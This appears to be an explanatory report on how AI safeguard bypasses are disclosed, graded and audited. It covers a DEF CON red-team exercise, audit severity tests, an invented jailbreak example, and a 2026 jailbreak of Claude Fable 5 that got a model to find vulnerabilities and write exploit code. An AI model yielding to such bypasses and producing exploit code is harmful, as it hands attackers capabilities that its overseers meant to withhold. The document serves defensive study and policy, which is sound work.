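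Developers can try to build protection into the weights before release. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on one such method, removing dangerous material from an open-weight protein model's training data. It found the method effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so someone with a copy might restore the missing ability with further training. An embargo on a weakness in a released open-weight model can delay attackers and give the developer time to improve the next version, but it can't lead to a fix for the copies already in circulation.

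### The British advice of September 2025

*From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute (AISI), considered how much of the software disclosure process could apply to AI safeguards. Kate S and Kirk started from the NCSC's vulnerability disclosure toolkit. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also drew on AISI's evaluations of safeguards and its role in judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They distinguished "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay for reports, from disclosure programmes.

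They broadly welcomed such programmes, which they hoped would help maintain safeguards after release, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers a chance to practise. According to the principles that Infosecurity Magazine reports, a programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what success looks like. The developer should look for weaknesses itself and deal with what it finds before inviting anyone else. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share it. An ID linked to the exact conversation would help with the problem of changing versions, but the developer would still have to repeat the attempt many times to learn how often it works.

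The authors also cautioned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Rowe reports that developers should first have mature security management and a working disclosure process, or they might not handle the reported bypasses properly. A small company that launches a bounty to look responsible could receive many working jailbreaks and have nobody to fix them.

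The post leaves several of the hardest questions for further research, including how developers should repair reported weaknesses, how they might work together on attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. It also doesn't settle how public a programme should be or what to offer participants. The post is better read as advice on running a programme than as a finding that the software process works for safeguards.

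### Judging a flaw against what the developer promised

Scope is hard to define clearly when people disagree about what a model should do. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers gave courts documents that cited judgments a chatbot had invented. One involved ChatGPT and the other Google's Bard. The clients and the courts were harmed, although there was no attacker. McGregor and colleagues ask whether this was an unfortunate but expected result of a known error rate or a deeper problem that someone should have disclosed. The CVE definition of a vulnerability does not help answer that question.

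Cattell and colleagues propose judging each system against its developer's description of it, in a process they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that sets out the system's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits, including known problems the developer won't or can't fix within about a year). The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model but not in another. Meta's card for Llama 2 makes many claims that the model could violate. Mistral released its model with a sparse card, as a base for other developers to build on, so there are far fewer claims that a flaw report could cite.

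One of their examples of a stated intent is a malware detector that misses no more than 10% of malicious files for any customer with over 100 computers. If a customer reports that it missed 3 out of 20, that is weak evidence of a flaw, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 3 or more about a third of the time. The chance of the same detector missing 150 or more out of 1,000 is less than one in a million, so a report of that result would be strong evidence, provided the customer hadn't selected files the detector was especially likely to miss.

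The reporter submits samples, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the card. The developer first checks whether the data support the claim, and then whether the problem is within the scope and contrary to the intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. If it rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the developer's own test results and examine them in confidence, so the developer can defend itself without publishing trade secrets.

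An obvious objection is that developers write the standard by which others will judge them, so a developer can avoid violations by promising little. Cattell and colleagues partly answer this with their "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if the card doesn't list it. Someone would have to set the threshold, such as a percentage of users, and developers usually hold the figures. The panel also has no power over a developer that never agreed to take part. These gaps are serious, but the proposal at least gives the two sides a document to argue about.

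### The DEF CON exercise

A public trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately gave OLMo a model card with unachievable claims and challenged the audience to disprove them. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. Judges from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, assessed whether each flaw was significant, well supported and contrary to the card. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

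Most reports failed at the first stage. Many participants were used to software, where one working demonstration proves a bug, and they sent in single prompts that had produced something harmful. The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure. During the first day they added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 prize for systematic flaws. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the judges had excluded jailbreaks from the smaller prize. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single prompts, and again when they excluded jailbreaks, but he kept talking to them, learned to demonstrate general failures, and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

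The system itself also caused difficulties. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was connected to OLMo more permissively than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer, and OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. Many reports therefore reflected this connection at least as much as either model, and the participants had no way of knowing about it.

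The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful. Sometimes that depended on why the user wanted the information, or on the country, since a religious image can be taboo in one place and celebrated in another. Some decisions required a lawyer or someone who could recognise a dangerous chemical formula. The software didn't let participants label each output as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their assessments in free text. The automatic scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. Spot checks of several reports showed that the argument didn't match the data. The judges could check this because the system recorded every prompt and answer, which also kept participants from submitting only the failures.

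The exercise shows that people from software security can learn to write statistical reports, at least with judges in the room to coach them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that an online version would work without better tools and a way to filter out unreliable participants. The exercise is weaker evidence for Coordinated Flaw Disclosure as a whole. The vendor's side judged the reports, with volunteers to help participants make their case, so this didn't test the independent panel. Cattell and Ghosh, two of the three people who proposed the framework, also co-wrote the paper. The card was written to be impossible to live up to, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many reports an ordinary card would attract.

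The fixes were modest. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although its model card implied it supported all common uses. The judges changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make harm much less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure it, and OLMo could still give the same advice to anyone who hadn't read the card. The jailbreak reports were to inform the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

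## When is a weakness substantial enough to change an assurance conclusion?

An assessor who checks a developer's claims must decide whether a flaw changes the conclusion that customers, investors and regulators will read. Financial auditors state their conclusions in one of four standard forms. A clean opinion means the auditor found nothing seriously wrong with the accounts. A qualified opinion accepts them except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion rejects them. An auditor who couldn't see enough to judge issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion.

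AI assessors have no agreed rule for deciding when a weakness is substantial enough to change their conclusion. They could ask whether it undermines a claim that readers rely on, whether it could cause harm above a set level, or whether an attacker of limited means could exploit it. If a developer advertises a model as safe and the model gives anyone who asks instructions for making a nerve agent, the weakness is substantial under all three tests. Many other findings are substantial under one test but not another, so the assessor's conclusion depends on which test they use.

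### Claims that readers rely on

The reliance test comes from financial auditing. Auditors of large American companies check both the accounts and the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* distinguishes two ways a control can be deficient. In a deficiency of design, the company has no such rule, or has one that wouldn't work even if everyone followed it. In a deficiency of operation, the rule is sound, but staff skip it or lack the authority or competence to apply it.

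The American standard for these audits is *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Under it, the auditor must judge how severe each known deficiency is. The most severe kind is a material weakness. CFGI's *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses* quotes the definition as a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves "a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement" in the accounts "will not be prevented or detected on a timely basis". A misstatement is material if it is big enough to influence investors. In wording reproduced by the audit-software company Fieldguide, a significant deficiency is "less severe than a material weakness, yet important enough to merit attention" from the people who oversee the company's reporting.

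The severity of a weakness depends on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting misstatement could be, not on whether a misstatement has occurred. If staff have paid out millions of dollars without a required second approval, the weakness may be material even if every payment was legitimate. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage.

Small deficiencies can also be material in combination. Suppose one clerk can add new suppliers to the payment system without review, and nobody compares invoices with the goods that arrive. Either gap alone might be tolerable, because the other check would probably expose a false supplier. With both gaps, the clerk can invent a supplier and pay it. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to consider deficiencies together when they affect the same account. Auditors should also take into account a compensating control,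 such as a manager's monthly review, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A manager who only glances at the monthly total wouldn't notice the false supplier.

A single material weakness means the auditor can't call the company's controls effective and must give an adverse opinion on them. The accounts may still be correct and receive a clean opinion. Fieldguide reports that 8% of non-accelerated filers, which are mostly smaller listed companies, disclosed material weaknesses in fiscal 2023/2024.

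The grade also determines who hears about the problem. The auditor reports material weaknesses in writing to management and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts). The company must also disclose them in its public filings. The auditor reports significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee and gives management a written list of the rest. Auditors don't have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness, so they shouldn't say they found no lesser deficiencies. An AI assessor who spent three weeks looking for universal jailbreaks should be equally careful about saying a model has no less serious jailbreaks.

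Much of this carries over to AI. A developer's published statement about its safeguards corresponds to the accounts, and the procedures that keep the statement true, such as retesting before each release, correspond to the controls. But accountants measure misstatements in money, so they can compare an error in payroll with one in sales, while AI assessors have no common unit for comparing a jailbreak with a biased hiring model. Accountants can also often put an upper limit on the possible error, since a company usually can't overstate an account by more than the amount it recorded, but nobody can calculate a similar maximum for a jailbreak.

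The standard of comparison is also less firmly established for AI. The American auditor and the company's managers must judge the controls against the same recognised framework. AI developers mostly write their own, and Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for the content of a safety policy. An assessor therefore has little to find materially wrong when a developer makes few promises. Cattell and colleagues faced the same difficulty with model cards.

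### Harm above a set level

The harm test covers developers that promise little, because its threshold applies whatever the company has claimed. The threshold might be help that would let an untrained person kill someone, or damage above a certain sum. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set limits on the risk from companies in certain domains, while private institutions work out how to meet those limits efficiently. Legal definitions of serious incidents and numerical scales for jailbreaks also set thresholds for harm.

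An assessor who applies the harm test has to estimate harm that hasn't happened. For a jailbreak, the estimate depends on how many people would use it, what they could already do without the model, and what else might stop them. Two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten, and if the threshold lies between their estimates, only one will report the weakness as substantial.

The threshold also has to specify whether it applies to one event or to the total. A small loss of $20 per affected user adds up to $2 million if a fault affects one in a thousand of a model's 100 million users. A threshold on the total would hold developers with the most users to the strictest standard for the same fault, which is reasonable if the purpose is to limit harm but makes products harder to compare.

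### Attackers of limited means

The closest precedent for the attacker test is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Twelve governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and the United States, contributed to its current methodology. A laboratory tests a particular version of a product against attackers of an assumed strength, called their attack potential.

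Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lists five factors for calculating the attack potential that an attack requires:

- the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out, in bands from less than a day to more than six months
- the attacker's expertise, from a layman to several experts in different fields
- knowledge of the product, from public information to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know
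- the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker has access to the product
- the equipment needed

An attacker can often substitute one factor for another, for example by buying a tool instead of spending months learning a skill. The evaluator rates the least demanding combination that would work. The rating is Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High.

Suppose a laboratory tests a payment card against attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential and finds a weakness that takes Moderate potential to exploit. Common Criteria calls this a residual vulnerability. The card can still pass because the assumed attackers can't exploit the weakness where customers will use the card. If the manufacturer had asked for testing against attackers with Moderate potential, the same weakness would be exploitable and the card would fail.

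The report to the certification body lists residual vulnerabilities, though not necessarily all of them. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products under the scheme, requires only those that an attacker one category above the assumed one could exploit, because testers typically wouldn't recognise anything harder to exploit as a potential vulnerability.

Weaknesses don't always remain residual. If a company builds a certified component into a larger product, the next evaluator has to check whether the reasons for treating its weaknesses as residual still hold. For instance, an operating system may have passed because a vulnerable service was switched off, but the larger product may switch it on. Two weaknesses that are harmless separately may also be exploitable together. Evaluators also reconsider old attacks that new technology has made much easier.

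This approach suits jailbreaks in some ways. AISI reports the hours its testers needed, and FAR.AI estimates the attacker's costs in dollars. The factor for knowledge of the product could also be used to adjust for the fact that AISI could see OpenAI's classifier labels, which ordinary attackers can't. But the methodology's numerical values are only a guide. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and expects evaluators to adjust them for different technologies.

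The biggest problem with using ratings of attacker effort for AI is that attacks can be copied. An expert may spend three months finding a universal jailbreak and then post it on a forum, where a beginner can use it in a minute. The rating describes the expert's effort, but most of the harm may come from beginners. Software exploits also spread, but an attack with a forged payment card still requires equipment each time, whereas a jailbreak may require only a text box. An assessor therefore needs separate ratings for finding a jailbreak and for using it once it is public.

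Common Criteria also certifies a fixed version in a described setting, while an AI developer may change its classifier every week. The attacker test considers an attacker's expertise and equipment, so it doesn't apply to weaknesses that need no attacker. For example, a coding model that deletes its user's work could be very harmful without any attacker being involved.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

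In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues combine ideas from financial auditing with methods for verifying arms-control agreements. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not measure how severe a weakness is.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could still miss |
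|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months. Some access to the model's internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
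| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

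They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

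A clean conclusion at AAL-1 means only that a few weeks of testing turned up nothing glaring, and that the auditor took much of what the company said on trust. An adverse conclusion can be much firmer, even at AAL-1. If the auditor can reproduce a working jailbreak, that finding hardly depends on whether the company was honest about everything else. The PCAOB similarly says that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a financial control doesn't work than to conclude that it does.

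Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading impression of the developer. For instance, an auditor might approve the public chatbot and never see an internal version with wider permissions. Or the company might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Auditors should therefore also examine how staff make release decisions, who is responsible for safety, how the company uses its computing power, and whether employees cut corners.

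The audit report would state the scope of the work, including what the auditor left out and why. If the company refused access to something, the report should say so. It would also give the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them and recommendations for fixing problems. As far as confidentiality allows, the auditor would include enough documentation for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps.

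The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the company could publish with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If the company and auditor disagreed about redactions, they would go to arbitration or follow a standards body's rules. For a jailbreak, the full report could describe the technique, while the summary would state only which claim it affects. This protects the public from people who might copy the technique, but a hospital that has built a product on the model would also see only the summary.

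Before the report is final, the company could correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor had missed and reply to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record the replies and include them in the report where appropriate, so that readers could see what the company disputed. The company might also repair a weakness before publication. Brundage and colleagues allow for this but don't specify how long the repair must hold before the conclusion can change. Under the PCAOB's standard for financial auditors, a new control must have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test it. If the auditor has already reported a material weakness, the PCAOB's *AS 6115* provides for a separate engagement to check whether the weakness still exists, and management has to supply documented evidence.

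Each conclusion would also name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it until someone had reviewed it. Annual or half-yearly reviews might be enough for governance, but a new release should trigger its own review, and software would have to monitor the model's day-to-day behaviour. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes are material. This is a serious gap, because conclusions would be useless if they lapsed after every small update, but could be wrong if they stayed in force after a new classifier was introduced.

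### An invented finding, judged by each test

In this invented example, a developer called Marlow tells its customers that its safeguards block at least 95% of requests for help breaking into computer systems, "including requests written to get around them". Several banks rely on this figure in their risk assessments. Marlow also says it retests the safeguards after every change to its classifier.

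During an AAL-2 audit, the assessors discover a jailbreak and try it on 400 test requests. The safeguards block 268, or 67%. At the promised rate, about 20 requests would have got through instead of 132, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Two specialists who could see the classifier's labels needed 15 working days to find the technique. They estimate that an outside expert would need about three months. Reviewers who read the 132 answers conclude that the answers add little to what free hacking tools already offer.

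The weakness is substantial under the reliance test because Marlow's claim explicitly covers attempts to get around the safeguards, the true figure is far below 95%, and the banks would presumably want to know.

The weakness isn't substantial enough to change the conclusion under the harm test. Suppose Marlow and the assessors had agreed that the threshold was enough help for an unskilled person to cause $10 million of damage. Answers that add little to what free tools provide would fall far short of that.

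The weakness also isn't substantial on the attacker test, at least for now. Marlow's safeguards are meant to withstand one skilled person working for a month without inside knowledge. Because the attack would take such a person three months, the weakness is a residual vulnerability. It would become exploitable as soon as someone posted the technique online.

The assessors' conclusion therefore depends on which test they agreed to use, and on how many claims they were judging:

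| Test and scope | Conclusion | What the assessors would write |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, with nine other claims that held up | Qualified | Marlow's safety claims were accurate for the version we tested, except that its safeguards blocked far fewer than 95% of hacking requests when we used one technique. |
| Reliance, this claim only | Adverse | Marlow's safeguards did not block 95% of hacking requests, as it claims. |
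| Harm | Clean | We found no weakness that could cause harm above the agreed level. |
| Attacker | Clean | We found no weakness that the assumed attacker could exploit. The full report describes one residual vulnerability. |

All four statements are true, but a bank that read only the word "clean" would still believe the 95% figure. Assurance is supposed to let other people rely on a claim, so the reliance test should decide the conclusion about that claim. The harm and attacker tests are better guides to how quickly Marlow should act and whom it should warn. They are also needed for weaknesses that no published claim covers.

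Marlow could respond by changing the claim to "95% of ordinary requests". Marlow might then pass its next audit even though the same jailbreak still worked. The assessors could prevent a misunderstanding by stating in the public summary that Marlow had narrowed its claim.

Suppose the assessors also ask about the promise to retest, and the staff say they always keep it. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just by asking people, so the assessors request the records. Marlow changed the classifier 12 times during the year and has no test results for 5 of the changes. This weakness in Marlow's practices is a deficiency of operation, because the rule is sound but staff didn't follow it.

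The attacker test doesn't apply to missing tests, and nobody can say how much harm they might cause. On the reliance test, the missing tests alone might be only a significant deficiency if the other seven showed the safeguards working well. Combined with the jailbreak, they are a material weakness, because Marlow's safeguards can fall far short of the published figure and Marlow has no dependable way to notice when a change makes them worse.

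Marlow's evening review of suspicious accounts, which it might cite as a compensating control, comes too late because an attacker with the jailbreak can get the answers within an hour. The assessors would give an adverse conclusion on Marlow's safeguard controls, while their conclusion on the ten published claims could remain qualified.

If Marlow had refused to hand over the test records, a financial auditor would usually disclaim an opinion or withdraw. When a company has no good reason for refusing, Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the auditor draw a negative inference. If a senior manager had known about the missing tests and lied to the assessors, that would matter more than the five tests. The PCAOB treats fraud by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness, whether or not the amount is material.

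## What happened when a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and they had no agreed threshold for deciding. The government restricted the model three days after its release, and Anthropic then took it offline worldwide for nearly 19 days.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps companies find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

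According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned that narrower jailbreaks were possible, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

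Within about two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon promptly reported the finding to Anthropic, as a finder would under coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of other developers' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called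 senior officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the demand came in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time and that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model.

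Under American export rules, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) calls this the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed those powers for models that people use over the internet.

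### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Anthropic had a strong financial interest in this result, because it had filed to list its shares and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. But anyone who has Amazon's report can easily check Anthropic's claim, because people outside the company can use the same models.

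Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers tested the models on code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. She considers what Fable 5 did ordinary defensive work, and says the resulting scripts tested whether a repair had worked. Moussouris sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

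Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is good evidence that defenders valued these models but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories hadn't read the report.

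David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made the fullest public argument for the government in a post summarised by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

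The administration and Anthropic had already clashed earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court over it. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken model had produced with what other models could produce, while officials worried about what else the jailbroken model might produce. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. If the technique also worked on tasks that only Mythos can do, the comparison with Haiku would be irrelevant. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account of the relaunch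 gives no results from trying it on harder tasks.

Anthropic also says the finding fell within what it calls a safety margin. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. By the company's account, the jailbreak only unlocked something it had been blocking as a precaution.

That description is reasonable for finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well. In a follow-up post after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four categories and put exploit development in the second most dangerous. Moussouris would presumably reply that defenders need code like this to test their repairs. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on this kind of code, so the disagreement is largely about whether to treat it as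 a tool for defenders or for attackers.

### What is not on the public record

No government technical assessment of the jailbreak is public. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Sacks was passing on what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. So outsiders can examine Anthropic's reasons for calling the jailbreak minor, but they can't tell whether government experts tested it on harder tasks or what they found.

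The accounts of that Friday also conflict. Sacks says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan reports that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and that the order was a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic says that before the 90-minute deadline, the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat. Officials may have pressed Anthropic for hours without explaining the threat in any detail, but the accounts can't all be right about when the warnings began.

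Some of the government's reasons may have had little to do with Amazon's report. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. By then Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos.

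Amazon's role is also unclear. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make the finding closer to a commissioned test than an unsolicited report. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. According to GeekWire, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. That stake makes a simple commercial motive for harming Anthropic less likely, though Amazon also has government customers and its own software to protect.

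### The relaunch

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" it, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

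Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, that view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the department's order.

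Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. She was at least partly right, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The classifier was for cybersecurity, so it may not explain the biology complaints.

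Anthropic opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and let them test the fix. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, which President Trump ordered on 2 June. All of these commitments are voluntary.

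### What became of the planned agreement

On 18 June Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were negotiating a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic did start drafting a severity scale, but with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version after the relaunch and invited comments.

Meanwhile, the government was writing a broader framework for testing advanced models, also under the order of 2 June. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying it was complete by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House presented it to those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI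 rulebook private* (2026).

However, the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only companies that chose to take part would learn the details. The public therefore didn't know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it set, or whether it included a rule for jailbreaks. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

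A public agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't specify a single testing method. It doesn't set a common threshold either, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually lead to one.

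Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the suspension a "wake-up call" about depending on technology that another country can switch off. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that Senate Democrats in Washington called the administration's approach to AI "unpredictable".

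### Acting without an agreed threshold

The three tests for a substantial vulnerability give different results here too. Anthropic had said that narrow jailbreaks were possible, so finding one didn't contradict its published claims and wasn't substantial on the reliance test. Whether the finding passed the harm test depends on the evidence about harder tasks, which isn't public. Anthropic's position is weakest on the attacker test, because Amazon's researchers apparently needed no more than a couple of days. But they were experts at a company that already had access to Mythos, so an ordinary attacker might have needed longer.

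With an agreed threshold, the two sides would at least have known which of these questions to argue about. Without one, much depended on chance, such as Jassy already having a call with the White House scheduled. The government also had no graded response ready. Anthropic got an hour and a half, according to its source, while software vendors usually get weeks to repair a reported vulnerability.

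A threshold might not have kept Fable 5 online, because officials who suspected Chinese access, or who had wanted export controls before the launch, might have acted anyway. This case also doesn't show whether the suspension prevented attacks, because nobody knows what would have happened if the model had stayed online.

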